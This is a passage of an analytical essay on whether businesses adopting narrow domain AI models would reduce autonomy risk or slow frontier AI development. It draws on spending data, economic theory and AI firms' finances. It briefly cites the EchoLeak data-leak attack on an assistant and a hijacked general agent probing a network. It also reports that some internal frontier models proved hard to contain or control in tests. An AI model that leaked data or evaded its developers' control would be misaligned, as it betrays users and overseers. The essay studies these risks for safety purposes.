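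As with the insurer's claims pipeline, most of this protection comes from narrow permissions. EchoLeak depended on an assistant that read messages from strangers, had access to private files and could produce output that left the company. A legal model with the same access to a law firm's files could leak them in the same way. A firm that keeps a general model could block it from reading both outside email and confidential files in the same task.

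A narrow model offers some extra protection if an attacker gains control of it. A hijacked general agent could search the company's network for weaknesses or write convincing messages to its staff, while a hijacked model that classifies insurance letters can only misfile them. An attacker who stole a copy of that model could use it only to sort insurance letters.

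## Are buyers moving to domain models?

Companies are buying more domain models, but most of their spending on AI models still goes to general-purpose ones. Many buyers add a domain model without giving up their general one.

### Models, tokens and money

Whether a company has moved to domain models depends on whether one counts models, tokens or spending. Suppose an insurer runs nine small domain models for jobs such as sorting letters and pricing repairs, and one general agent for everything else. Each domain model processes a billion tokens a month at $0.20 per million, and the general agent processes six billion at $5 per million. Domain models then make up nine of the insurer's ten models and process 60% of its tokens, but account for only about 6% of its spending.

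| Measure | Nine domain models | One general agent | Domain models' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Tokens per month | 9 billion | 6 billion | 60% |
| Spending per month | $1,800 | $30,000 | 6% |

Almost all of the models this insurer uses are domain models, but they are cheap, and most of its spending on models goes to the developer of a general-purpose model.

The amount of work that general agents do is a better guide to autonomy risk than the number of models, and spending is the right measure for the developer's income. Shares of either can mislead. If the insurer added ten more domain models and changed nothing else, the domain models' share would rise on every measure, but the general agent would still do the same work as before.

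### Gartner's forecast

The best-known forecast comes from Gartner, which sells research and advice to both buyers and makers of technology. Its *3 Bold and Actionable Predictions for the Future of GenAI* (2025) predicts that by 2027 more than half of the generative AI models that enterprises use will be specific to an industry or business function, up from about 1% in 2023. This forecast uses the number of models, the least useful of the three measures.

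In October, Gartner (2025) expected the share of domain models to pass one half by 2028, but its December page gives the date as 2027. Neither page gives a current count, so they don't show how far the share has risen from 1%. The count is also easy to inflate, because a company that fine-tunes one base model for 20 departments has 20 domain models, even if each is a small correction running on the same base.

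In a separate forecast, Gartner (2025) predicts that by 2027 organisations will use small, task-specific models at least three times as much as general-purpose language models.

Gartner's spending estimates give a better idea of progress so far. In July, Gartner (2026) published these figures, in billions of dollars:

| Type of model | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ("foundation") models | 11.4 | 23.4 | 104% |
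| Domain and other specialised models | 1.6 | 4.9 | 210% |
| Specialised models' share | 12% | 17% | |

Specialised models are gaining share, and spending on them in 2025 exceeded the $1.1 billion that Gartner (2025) had forecast that summer. But general models still account for nearly four-fifths of the increase in spending in 2026, and the gap between the two widens from about $10 billion to $18 billion. If both growth rates continued, spending on specialised models would catch up around 2030, but few markets triple every year for that long.

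Gartner also has a commercial interest in the trend. In July 2026 it offered technology vendors a webinar called *Domain AI Is Taking Over*, on how to profit from specialised models. The webinar's description also lists obstacles, including scarce data, sceptical buyers and the work of keeping models up to date.

Gartner named domain language models one of its ten top trends for 2026 but left them off its 2027 list, which the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi (2026) gives in full in *Gartner Releases Top Ten Technology Trends for 2027*. The new list includes quantitative models, which work with numbers instead of text. Gartner expects these to replace language models in 25% of prediction and modelling tasks by 2030, according to *Understanding 2027 in "Three Dishes"* (Tao, 2026). A quantitative model could be much narrower than a legal model built on Qwen. However, Gartner advises having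 a language model interpret the problem and divide it up first, so the buyer would still need a language model.

### Companies that build their own

Forrester, a competitor of Gartner, described a wave of new company models in September 2026. It thinks the moment for fine-tuned models has "finally arrived" because open-weight models are better and the tools for training them further are cheaper. Its examples include Thomson, Tenet and TravelersLLM, which the insurer Travelers announced for underwriting research. Another is Indus, which the Indian company Tech Mahindra tuned for Hindi and other languages. Indus is specialised only by language, since a model that works in Hindi can still do any kind of task.

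Forrester also points to companies that gave up building general models. Databricks stopped work on its DBRX model because of the cost, and ServiceNow stopped updating its own model and now supports other companies' models. Neither was a leading developer of frontier models, so their withdrawal changes little at the top of the market. Forrester itself calls the flow of new fine-tuned models "still a relative trickle", and it ends the article by inviting clients to book a guidance session on the subject.

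The companies that host these models report much larger numbers. Fireworks AI, which runs open-weight models for other businesses, increased its volume from 15 trillion tokens a day to more than 40 trillion in about a year, according to a funding announcement on the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan website. *Inference is Accelerating* (2026), a report by the investment firm Activant Capital, puts fine-tuned models' share of that volume at 95%. It also reports that the medical search service OpenEvidence makes billions of calls a week to fine-tuned models on another host, Baseten.

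These figures need some caution because at least one of them must be badly wrong. Activant Capital estimates that OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, handles 5% to 10% of the world's tokens, and repeats a claim by Fireworks that it processes about nine times as many as OpenRouter. Fireworks would then process 45% to 90% of the world's tokens, which is hard to believe when Google, OpenAI and Amazon all serve models on a huge scale.

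Fine-tuned models also aren't necessarily narrow. Cursor, one of the customers running them, sells coding tools, and coding is the specialism that reduces autonomy risk least. Fireworks says in its announcement that its customers use customised models to "complement" closed frontier models, even though Fireworks would benefit if customised models replaced closed ones.

### What companies pay for

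Payment records are better evidence than forecasts because they show what companies bought. The most detailed public ones come from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment to more than 85,000 American businesses. In *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian (2026), reports that the flagship models of Anthropic (Opus and Fable) and OpenAI (Sol and Astra) took 69.5% of AI spending in October 2026, up from 67.7% in September.

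As far as Ramp can see, very little of the money that didn't go to flagship models went to domain models. Most of it went to cheaper general models, usually from Anthropic or OpenAI. Ramp found that those two developers together received 95.6% of its customers' spending on tokens in the week ending October 23, and that xAI and Google received another 4.1%.

The flagships look weaker when measured by tokens. Their share fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45% in September, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. Some companies had made a cheaper model the default for all staff, and most of the growth came from models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. A model's share of tokens can also be quite different from its share of spending. In its first month, Fable 5 made up 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of the dollars they spent,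 according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*.

Kharazian also reports that, among Ramp's customers, 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that goes to OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of these businesses are venture-backed technology, finance and technical services companies. Engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department. Customer support accounts for 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June, and all other departments together account for about 15%.

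This seriously weakens the hope that hospitals, insurers and law firms will shift the market toward domain models. Even if all their lawyers and claims handlers switched, most of the spending in Ramp's data would be unaffected, because it pays for software engineering. Customer support may be more promising. Kharazian thinks it suits fast, cheap models, and in *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* (2026) he names models designed for specific business uses as a threat to OpenAI's and Anthropic's growth.

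Two other sets of payment records count against a shift. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* covers 4.6 million firms from 2019 to 2025. Specialised tools, such as marketing software, were more common in the early years, and general-purpose services became more popular later. This is the opposite shift, although many of the early tools were quite unlike today's domain models. YipitData, which sells spending data to investors, found in July 2026 that the frontier developers still dominated among small and medium-sized businesses.

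### Who is missing from the data

Ramp counts only paid use, so it misses free tools and employees' personal accounts. It therefore leaves out OpenEvidence, one of the most successful specialised products, which is free to doctors. It would also miss most use of a model like the one for warranty claims, since a firm that runs a model on its own machines buys no tokens.

Ramp's customers are also more "tech-forward" than typical American businesses, according to its *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026). The report estimates that about 50% of US businesses pay for AI, whereas the government's survey found that 19% use it. Part of that gap exists because Ramp tracks payments rather than survey answers. Ramp's figures for tokens and individual models come only from customers who use its software for managing AI costs. Ramp warns that this group doesn't represent all its customers' AI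 spending, though it says the results point in a similar direction.

Other datasets can't show a shift to domain models even if there is one. Databricks' index of AI use by thousands of enterprises has separate charts for tokens and money, but it sorts models only into proprietary and open-weight.

Ramp's data therefore probably understate the use of domain models, especially in hospitals and small law firms. But the companies in the data do pay for general models, such as Anthropic's, even if they also use domain models that the data miss.

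### Cheap models and narrow models

Many reports of companies leaving the leading American developers are about price rather than specialisation. Lindy, a San Francisco start-up, sells AI assistants that manage people's email and calendars. NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had become Lindy's largest expense, ahead of the payroll for more than two dozen employees. In June 2026 Lindy's chief executive, Flo Crivello, announced that the company had moved all its traffic to DeepSeek-V4, an open-weight Chinese model that he said was ten times cheaper.

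Lindy's switch from Claude to DeepSeek-V4 replaced one general-purpose model with another, and its assistants still read messages and act on them. According to The Decoder's *AI startup Lindy ditched Claude entirely for Deepseek*, an American company hosts the model for Lindy. Crivello also said he would return to Anthropic if it cut its prices, so the switch may not be permanent.

Lindy is also unusual in having switched completely. Ramp estimates the use of open-weight models by counting businesses that pay for model-serving platforms, which offer access to hundreds of models. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* reports that 5.8% of AI-buying businesses paid for these platforms in June 2026, up from 4.5% in January. These businesses are heavy AI users adding cheap models to what they already have. Of them, 96.4% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic, and their median AI spending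 that June was $248 per employee, compared with $10.59 for all AI-buying businesses.

The growth of routing can also be mistaken for a move to domain models. A router is software that sends each request to a suitable model, perhaps a small one for a simple question and an expensive one for a hard problem. Mills (2026) reports in *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* that the payments company Stripe agreed in August to buy OpenRouter for more than $8 billion, and that the five most popular models on OpenRouter were all open. But according to Activant Capital, OpenRouter doesn't host fine-tuned models, so its rankings can't show a move to models that companies have tuned for one field.

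Routing could still help domain models in the long run. A company with a router can send claims to a claims model and everything else to a general one, without rebuilding its software each time it adds a model. The router also makes it easy to keep the general model. Matan Grinberg, who runs a routing company, told Mills that several kinds of developer can succeed, because routers bring their models more users and more work. He has an obvious interest in reassuring the developers, but Ramp's figures on overlapping purchases support his view.

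### Why buyers want specialised models

Buyers most often cite price as their reason for choosing domain models. *Do Smaller AI Models Threaten the Big Technology Companies?* (2026), a Financial Times exchange between John Burn-Murdoch and Sarah O'Connor, describes one large saving at the investment firm Bridgewater. The firm's experts first wrote detailed instructions for a model, but its accuracy stayed below 80%. Bridgewater then fine-tuned an open-weight Qwen model on how its investors work through problems. The fine-tuned model reached 85% accuracy, made nearly 30% fewer errors than frontier models, and cost one-fourteenth as much.

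Accuracy was a motive here as well as price. Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor think the advantage may last longer than usual because it comes from private knowledge that outside developers can't get. Training can draw on what an expert does, including what the expert can't put into written instructions.

Control of data is another attraction. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reports that companies want more assurance that nobody will use their data to train a competing product. Some also want to audit the model. Baseten, the hosting company, told Activant Capital that customers leave closed models partly because they can't own the parameters or check what has changed. An insurer might have to explain to a regulator why it paid a claim in March and refused an identical one in April. That is easier if the insurer controls when the model changes.

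But a general open-weight model also meets most of these needs. An insurer that downloads DeepSeek or Qwen and runs it on its own machines pays little, keeps its data private and has a model that stays the same. Only the need for accuracy clearly favours training a model for a particular field, and a model trained this way usually keeps its general abilities. Buyers sometimes get a narrower model because it is smaller and cheaper to run, but hardly any seem to choose a model because it is narrow.

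### What holds buyers back

Replacing a model is harder than it looks. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, describes an October survey by the technology news site VentureBeat of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of the respondents, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working system in the past year while keeping the software around it. These were their experiences:

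| Result of the swap | Share of companies that swapped |
|---|---|
| Took a few weeks or more of extra engineering | 70% |
| Took more than a month | 36% |
| Took almost no effort | 13% |
| New model did as well or better | 55% |
| Company had to rework the software or return to the old model | 45% |

Switching models is difficult because engineers write instructions, tools and tests to suit the model they started with, and a new one may behave differently. VentureBeat didn't ask whether the new models were cheaper or more specialised, so its survey can't show how hard it is to move to a domain model. That move is probably no easier than switching between two general models, since a domain model may also fail on requests just outside its field.

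PayPal fine-tuned a small model for a shopping agent, which improved its accuracy but not enough. It later decided to do less fine-tuning, partly because the work needs a specialist team and partly because the team has to repeat it whenever the company changes base models.

The advantage can also disappear before the buyer gets much use from it. Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor describe an earlier experiment in which Harvey and Fireworks improved an open-weight Kimi model by almost 40% on legal tasks, so that it matched the frontier models at one-eleventh of the cost. Days before the result was published, Anthropic released a new Opus model that retook the lead. The Kimi model was still cheaper, but a firm that had bought it to have the best legal model no longer had the best one.

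For some companies, even a large saving isn't worth the extra work. Jon Gordner, whose start-up Comment.io is building a document editor for programmers and AI agents, told NPR that a cheaper model would be a bad bargain if his team had to spend two or three weeks fixing its mistakes. He expects to look at open models again when Anthropic and OpenAI stop subsidising their subscriptions.

Many companies use both domain models and general ones. Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, uses small, tuned models for repetitive tasks such as matching people to jobs, and larger models for open-ended tasks. This division leaves the larger models with the work where an agent has the most freedom to act.

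## Would lost sales slow frontier development or move it elsewhere?

Hospitals, insurers and law firms could probably move to domain models without slowing frontier development much. OpenAI and Anthropic each have about $130 billion in hand, and they can use the computing capacity that some customers give up to serve other customers or do their own research. A large, lasting fall in sales across the industry would be more serious, because investors expect sales to repay them.

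### How market size affects research

Medicines provide some of the best evidence on how demand steers research. The effect is hard to measure because a bigger market attracts research, but a good new drug also creates a bigger market. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, addressed this problem by using changes in the age of the US population. When a large generation reaches its fifties, more people need the drugs taken at that age, regardless of what research drug companies have done.

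In one version of Acemoglu and Linn's paper, a 1% larger market led to 4% to 6% more new drugs in that category, including generics. A version circulated in January 2004 gives about 5% for non-generic drugs. Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015), in *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation*, used newer data and methods and found a far smaller effect of 0.23%. They estimate that one more new drug requires $2.5 billion of extra revenue on average.

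These percentages are elasticities. For a large change in the market, an elasticity of e implies:

new drugs after = new drugs before × (market after / market before)^e

If the market shrinks by a fifth, an elasticity of 5 means 67% fewer new drugs, and an elasticity of 0.23 means 5% fewer. The lower elasticity is more plausible for changes of this size, because with an elasticity of 5, doubling the market would bring 32 times as many new drugs, each earning on average a sixteenth as much as before. Few companies would invest on those terms.

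The effect is also weaker in AI than in medicine, because a frontier developer that loses hospitals as customers can sell the same model to software companies. An arthritis drug doesn't treat infections, so a company that loses its arthritis patients loses its reason to do that research.

Daron Acemoglu's more general theory, which he set out in *Directed Technical Change* (2002), covers the choice between two kinds of technology. In simplified form, the reward for improving one of them rather than the other is:

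relative reward = relative price × relative market size

Suppose spending shifts so that the market for domain models grows from a quarter to half the size of the market for general models. If prices stay the same, the relative reward for improving domain models doubles, which should draw some researchers and money to them. But buyers mostly choose domain models because they are cheap. If the price of domain models also halved, the relative reward would return to its original level. The theory also predicts only how developers divide their research. Because the market is growing so fast, general models could get a smaller share of the research and still get more of it every year.

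Acemoglu and three colleagues later applied the theory to energy in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012) and reached a conclusion more encouraging for the safety argument. If clean and dirty technologies are close substitutes, temporary support for the clean one can redirect research permanently, because researchers build on whatever has already advanced. Early buyers of domain models might start a similar process, but only if domain models advance independently of general ones, as weather models largely do. The leading legal models don't, because their developers start from Qwen or Kimi, so every improvement in those general models gives them a better base.

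### A domain model needs a base model

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described this kind of dependence in *General Purpose Technologies: "Engines of Growth"?* (1995). A general purpose technology, such as the steam engine, the electric motor or the semiconductor, is useful in many industries, keeps improving, and makes research in those industries more productive. A better motor makes it worth designing new machine tools, and a larger market for those tools then justifies further work on the motor. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg thought both kinds of innovation tend to happen too slowly, because neither side collects the full benefit its work brings to the other.

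If language models follow the same pattern, spending on legal and medical AI is part of the reason to build better general models. Economists call this derived demand. Families who buy houses create demand for bricks, even if they never think about bricks.

How much support a general-model developer gets from a domain sale depends on the product:

change in developers' income = share received × spending on the domain product − spending lost on the general model

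The table shows an insurer that stops paying a frontier developer $100 and spends $60 on something specialised. The numbers are illustrative.

| What the insurer buys | Share that reaches a general-model developer | Developers' net loss |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance product from the frontier developer itself | 100% | $40 |
| Vendor's product that runs on a hosted frontier model | 50% | $70 |
| Model fine-tuned from a free open-weight base | 0% | $100 |
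| Single-task model trained from scratch | 0% | $100 |

Buyers who choose AI products for a specific field may still be funding a frontier developer. According to Huxiu's *Anthropic's First Public Prospectus* (2026), a Chinese business site's account of Anthropic's stock market filing, the company offers products for science, finance, medicine, law, education and government. A hospital that buys the medical product still pays Anthropic.

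The vendor's product in the second row could raise a frontier developer's income, because the developer gets $30 for each of the vendor's customers. If the product's low price attracts seven insurers that previously bought no AI for every three that switch, the developer loses $300 and gains $300. With a higher proportion of new buyers, its income would rise.

When a narrow model is built on an open-weight base, the base's developer gets no payment, although widespread use may help it attract staff, investors or customers for its other services. Models built this way, such as Thomson and Tenet, therefore matter more to this argument than the many legal and medical products that pay to use a frontier model. Single-task models need no base, but they take little business from general agents.

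### How much of a cut leaks away

Part of any cut in the use of general agents would leak away to other customers, because computing power would become cheaper.

Call total use 100 units, and suppose that hospitals and insurers cut theirs by D units. The elasticity of supply, s, is the percentage by which providers cut their capacity when the price falls by 1%. The elasticity of demand, d, is the percentage by which customers increase their use when the price falls by 1%. If the price falls by x%, supply and demand match again when:

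s × x = D − d × x

The left side is the capacity that providers withdraw. The right side is the original cut minus the extra use that lower prices encourage. Solving for x gives D/(s + d), and so:

fall in total use = D × s/(s + d)

leakage = d/(s + d)

Here are the results for a cut of 20 units when d is 1. The elasticities are illustrative, and the formula is approximate and works best for small changes.

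| | Supply responds little (s = 0.2) | Supply responds a lot (s = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in price | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| Extra use by others | 16.7 units | 6.7 units |
| Fall in total use | 3.3 units | 13.3 units |
| Leakage | 83% | 33% |

The middle column is closer to the short run. Data centres and chips already exist, and an owner would rather rent them out cheaply than leave them idle. The last column is closer to the long run, when companies can respond to low prices by ordering fewer chips and cancelling planned buildings. A change in buyers' habits might therefore have very little effect if it lasted a year, but could have much more if it lasted a decade.

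Leakage also depends on how strongly people respond to cheaper AI. If d were 3 instead of 1, total use would fall by only 8 units even in the long run. A high d is plausible because AI has many potential uses that are too expensive today. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 5.5 completes tasks for about 40% less than Opus 5. Huxiu points out that customers could respond by spending less or by giving it many more tasks.

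The formula counts all computing equally. This matters for safety because some of the "others" work at the AI companies. Anthropic runs its Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips as a single pool, and its software moves work to whichever chips offer the best value. Capacity that an insurer stops using could go to experiments on the next model within days. Total use might then fall slightly while the riskiest use rose.

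Training a frontier model responds to sales in a different way, because the developer pays for it once, however many customers it has. Put simply, a developer will go ahead if:

expected profit from sales + value of the model for research > cost of training

Suppose a model would bring in $30 billion in profit, save $5 billion in research costs and cost $10 billion to train. If lost sales cut the profit by a fifth, the total benefit would still be $29 billion, well above the training cost. Lost sales would affect the decision to train only if the project was barely worth doing or the developer couldn't raise the money.

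### What Anthropic lives on

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document US companies publish before selling shares to the public. The filing gave the most detailed view of a frontier developer's finances, and an updated version a week later added third-quarter results. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) collects press reports on both versions, and *AI: Anthropic's S-1* (Parekh, 2026) covers the original in detail.

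| 2026 | Revenue ($ billion) | Growth on previous quarter | Operating profit or loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 4.7 | 132% | −1.7 |
| Second quarter | 11.6 | 144% | +1.0 |
| Third quarter | 17.0 | 47% | −0.6 |

Anthropic spent about $5 billion on short-term computing power in the third quarter, when it made an operating loss, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. It needed so much computing power that it bought extra at short notice. Losing some customers would partly help a company in that position, because it would reduce the strain on its computing power.

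Parekh reports that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. More than three-quarters of the money raised came in the first half of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company has spent very little of its investors' money.

Sales still matter to Anthropic because they currently pay most of its bills, with investors' money as a reserve. Its revenue from the start of 2023 to June 2026 was about $21 billion, and its cash was about $9 billion less than the amount it had raised, so customers seem to have paid for roughly two-thirds of its spending. This estimate is crude because revenue and cash don't arrive at the same time, but it fits with the $3.9 billion that the company's operations brought in during the first half of 2026.

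The reserve exists because of Anthropic's spending commitments. Its commitments for computing power came to about $800 billion in the October filing, and Rijo gives $895.4 billion for the amended version. They include about $161 billion in five-year leases for Google's chips, which Anthropic gets through the chipmaker Broadcom, and agreements worth about $115 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon. If Anthropic paid evenly over ten years, it would spend about $90 billion a year, more than its revenue of $68 billion a year at the third-quarter rate.

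Anthropic therefore needs sales to keep growing quickly, and a long stagnation would hurt it badly. But the commitments also make supply slow to respond to lost sales, as in the middle column of the leakage table. Unless it can renegotiate, Anthropic will be paying for this capacity for years whether or not insurers want it, so Anthropic probably wouldn't leave it idle.

Hospitals, insurers and law firms would be unlikely to cause a stagnation by themselves. In Ramp's payment data, all departments other than engineering and customer support make up about 15% of AI spending. If the same were true of Anthropic's revenue, and half of that 15% moved to domain models, the company would lose 7.5% of its sales. At its third-quarter growth rate, it would make up the loss in less than three weeks.

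Lost sales would reduce revenue quickly. Huxiu reports that Anthropic billed 83% of its 2025 revenue by usage, so most customers who move work elsewhere stop paying for it at once. But Anthropic puts its net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning that a given group of customers was spending about nine times as much as in the earlier period. Insurers who moved a few tasks to a claims model while expanding all their other uses would still be paying Anthropic more than before.

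Anthropic's strategy suggests that stronger competition might even speed up its research. Its prospectus describes two loops. In one, use helps to improve Claude, and in the other, growth attracts investment for more frontier research. Mowshowitz reads the core of the business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to do the research that produces better AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Anthropic may exaggerate in the prospectus, since the document is meant to sell shares. But a developer that believed it would lose without closing the loop, and was already losing customers to cheap domain models, would have a strong reason to automate its research sooner.

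The share sale in November gave Anthropic still more protection. It raised $81 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, slightly less than expected (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). Some of that money may have gone to existing shareholders, who could also sell in the offering, but even half of the $81 billion would be more than Anthropic earned from customers in the first nine months of the year.

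### OpenAI's sales have stopped growing

OpenAI offers a rare chance to see what happens when a frontier developer's sales fall short. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal expectations, according to anonymous sources who spoke to the Wall Street Journal (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*). Annualised revenue is an informal measure that extends a short period's sales over a whole year, so two flat months don't prove much.

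OpenAI also depends on outside money far more than Anthropic does. Landymore puts OpenAI's operating loss for the latest quarter at $13.5 billion. Huxiu's *OpenAI Is Trapped in Growth* (2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at 1.7 times OpenAI's, which would make OpenAI's revenue about $10 billion, less than its operating loss. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year, 80% more than it planned in January, and another $40 billion next year. It has cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and had raised only about $11 billion by November 6.

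So weak sales have coincided with reluctant investors, as the safety argument would predict. But OpenAI still has enough money to last a long time in an industry where models go out of date in months. A source familiar with its finances told Forlini that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for about three years at next year's expected rate of spending.

OpenAI has so far responded to lost sales by looking for more customers. Huxiu reports that it has extended its partnerships with Salesforce and Amazon's cloud business, and has reversed a decision to stop supplying models to the coding company Cursor. Its annualised advertising revenue has risen from $2 billion to $3 billion, and it is also promoting its cybersecurity products. Putting models into more products does not obviously reduce risks, at least those from misuse.

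Reports attribute the slowdown to the poor reception of GPT-6.2 and competition from Anthropic, Google and others, not to a preference for narrow models. Some early testers disliked working with GPT-6.2, and one recommended Anthropic's Opus 5.5 over it for coding. When a programmer switches from OpenAI to Anthropic, total demand for general agents stays about the same, and the revenue OpenAI loses pays for research at Anthropic.

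### Investors expect sales

The best argument that lost sales would slow frontier research is that the reserves themselves depend on expected sales. Investors gave Anthropic $141 billion in exchange for a share of future profits. If they came to expect smaller profits, they would invest less in the next round.

A lost sale can therefore reduce a developer's funding as well as its revenue. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, about 22 times its annual revenue. If they kept to that ratio, losing $1 billion of annual revenue would reduce the company's value by about $22 billion. A 5% stake would then sell for about $1.1 billion less, so the developer would lose about as much in funding as it lost in sales that year. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a developer with plenty of cash might still worry about losing a small group of customers, especially if investors see their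 choices as a sign of what others will do.

On December 4, after the report about OpenAI's revenue, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 8% and shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell 12%. Part of Nvidia's fall probably came from a difficult Senate hearing that its chief executive attended the day before. If such falls lasted, data centre companies would find it harder to borrow and would build less, which could lead to the effects in the long-run column of the leakage table.

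Some of Anthropic's investors, however, have another reason to fund it, because they also sell to it. Amazon and Google, for example, sell it computing power. Google has bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares this year and may invest up to $30 billion more, while Amazon has bought about $5 billion and may add up to $20 billion. Broadcom has agreed to an arrangement worth up to $42 billion that helps Anthropic pay for its leases, and AMD may invest up to $5 billion. These companies get much of the money back as revenue, so they may keep investing for longer than a pension fund would. They still need Anthropic's customers to pay eventually, because otherwise they are only funding purchases of their own products.

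Anthropic's owners can also resist market pressure to some extent. The seven founders keep 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and an independent trust can appoint most of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must weigh its investors' interests against its stated mission. In principle, it could therefore continue expensive research that customers weren't paying for, or stop profitable research that it thought too dangerous.

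I put most weight on what investors believe about the market as a whole. OpenAI has had trouble raising $20 billion in the same season that Anthropic sold $81 billion of shares, so investors have been choosing between frontier developers, not leaving them. Domain models would change that only if they led investors to believe that general models will never earn much from anyone, including the software engineers who now bring in most of the revenue.

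### Where the capability could go

A developer that can't sell a model can still use it. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, which Axios published in November 2026, reports that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Some of these models have been hard to contain or control in tests, and staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Although staff are worried about safety rather than weak demand, this means that a frontier model can already be worth building before outside customers have paid to use it.

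Restricting a model to employees should reduce misuse risk, because outsiders can't use it to help with a cyberattack unless someone steals it. Autonomy risk may not fall at all, because an AI company is likely to use the model to write software and help train its successor. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Governments are another possible customer, and Anthropic already has products for them. They may care less about price than an insurer does and more about staying ahead of rivals. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company should not stop development, partly to keep authoritarian states from building AI first. A government that agreed could pay for frontier research even if every hospital in the country used a domain model, but it is much less certain that it would pay enough to replace commercial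 sales.

Development could also move to companies that don't depend on selling models. Amazon, which released its first open model, Ergo, in December 2026, can fund such work with income from its shops and data centres, and Google has a similar advantage. If OpenAI and Anthropic had less money, these companies might do a larger share of frontier research, and they would have less reason to respond to buyers' preferences about models.

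Developers of open-weight models would gain more directly from a move to domain models, since many domain models are built on theirs. If the leading developers slowed down and open-weight developers did not, the gap of about 6 to 12 months between them would soon close. The most capable models might then be ones that nobody can monitor or withdraw, which could make the risk of misuse higher than it is now.

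The followers might slow down too. Some of them train on the outputs of leading models, and they can copy a method only after someone else has found it. If the leading developers made less progress, the followers would have less to learn from, so they would not make up all of the lost progress.

### A partial test in November 2026

Anthropic recently held back new models voluntarily, which gives some indication of how much research depends on releasing them. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. It had also delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. No incident prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued.

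A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. The delay is evidence that it would slow down alone, at least for some weeks. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), argues that the delay is part of a bigger sacrifice, because Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety.

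Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. The group thinks its model slightly understates the effect.

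Both could be right, since a company can lose six weeks of its lead without slowing the field by as much. Rivals and Anthropic's own researchers keep working, and whatever Anthropic discovers in December can go into the run that starts in January. If weak sales delayed a training run but research continued, the effect on the field's progress would probably be similarly small.

Limits on how developers use their models seem to matter more. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout a period of rapid progress would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four. These are medians from very uncertain forecasts, and the group making them favours a much longer pause. Still, the wait restricts the use of new models for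 capabilities research, which losing customers might encourage.

The pause on releases is only a partial test of what lost sales would do. Anthropic kept selling its existing models, had just raised a record sum and could resume releases whenever it chose. A developer that had lost its customers would have less money and would not know when they would return, and after a few years it might have to cut research. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, which probably requires an agreement with China. Very large numbers of buyers of claims software and legal research tools would have to avoid general models for a very long time to have an effect on that scale.

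## Which rules could make buyers' choices limit general agents?

A law can limit general agents in a way buyers' preferences can't, because it also binds developers and customers who don't share those preferences. When hospitals and insurers choose domain models, developers can still sell general agents to everyone else, and those sales may offset much of the reduction in use. The European Union already treats narrow and general models differently, but it doesn't limit how many general agents anyone builds or uses. Stronger proposals would make developers pay for more of the harm their models cause, cap computing power or let governments block a model.

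### What a cap would change

Suppose a law capped the use of general agents at 80 units when customers wanted 100. If demand falls by 1% for each 1% rise in price, the price would have to rise by roughly 20% to reduce demand to 80. If insurers had already moved 10 units of work to domain models, customers would want only 90 units, and a price rise of roughly 10% would reduce demand to 80.

Total use is 80 units in both cases, so under a cap the insurers' choice doesn't reduce use further, but it makes the cap cheaper for everyone else. Good domain models could therefore help a cap pass and then survive companies' complaints about prices. That may be more useful than anything demand for these models could achieve without a law.

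### The EU's test for a general-purpose model

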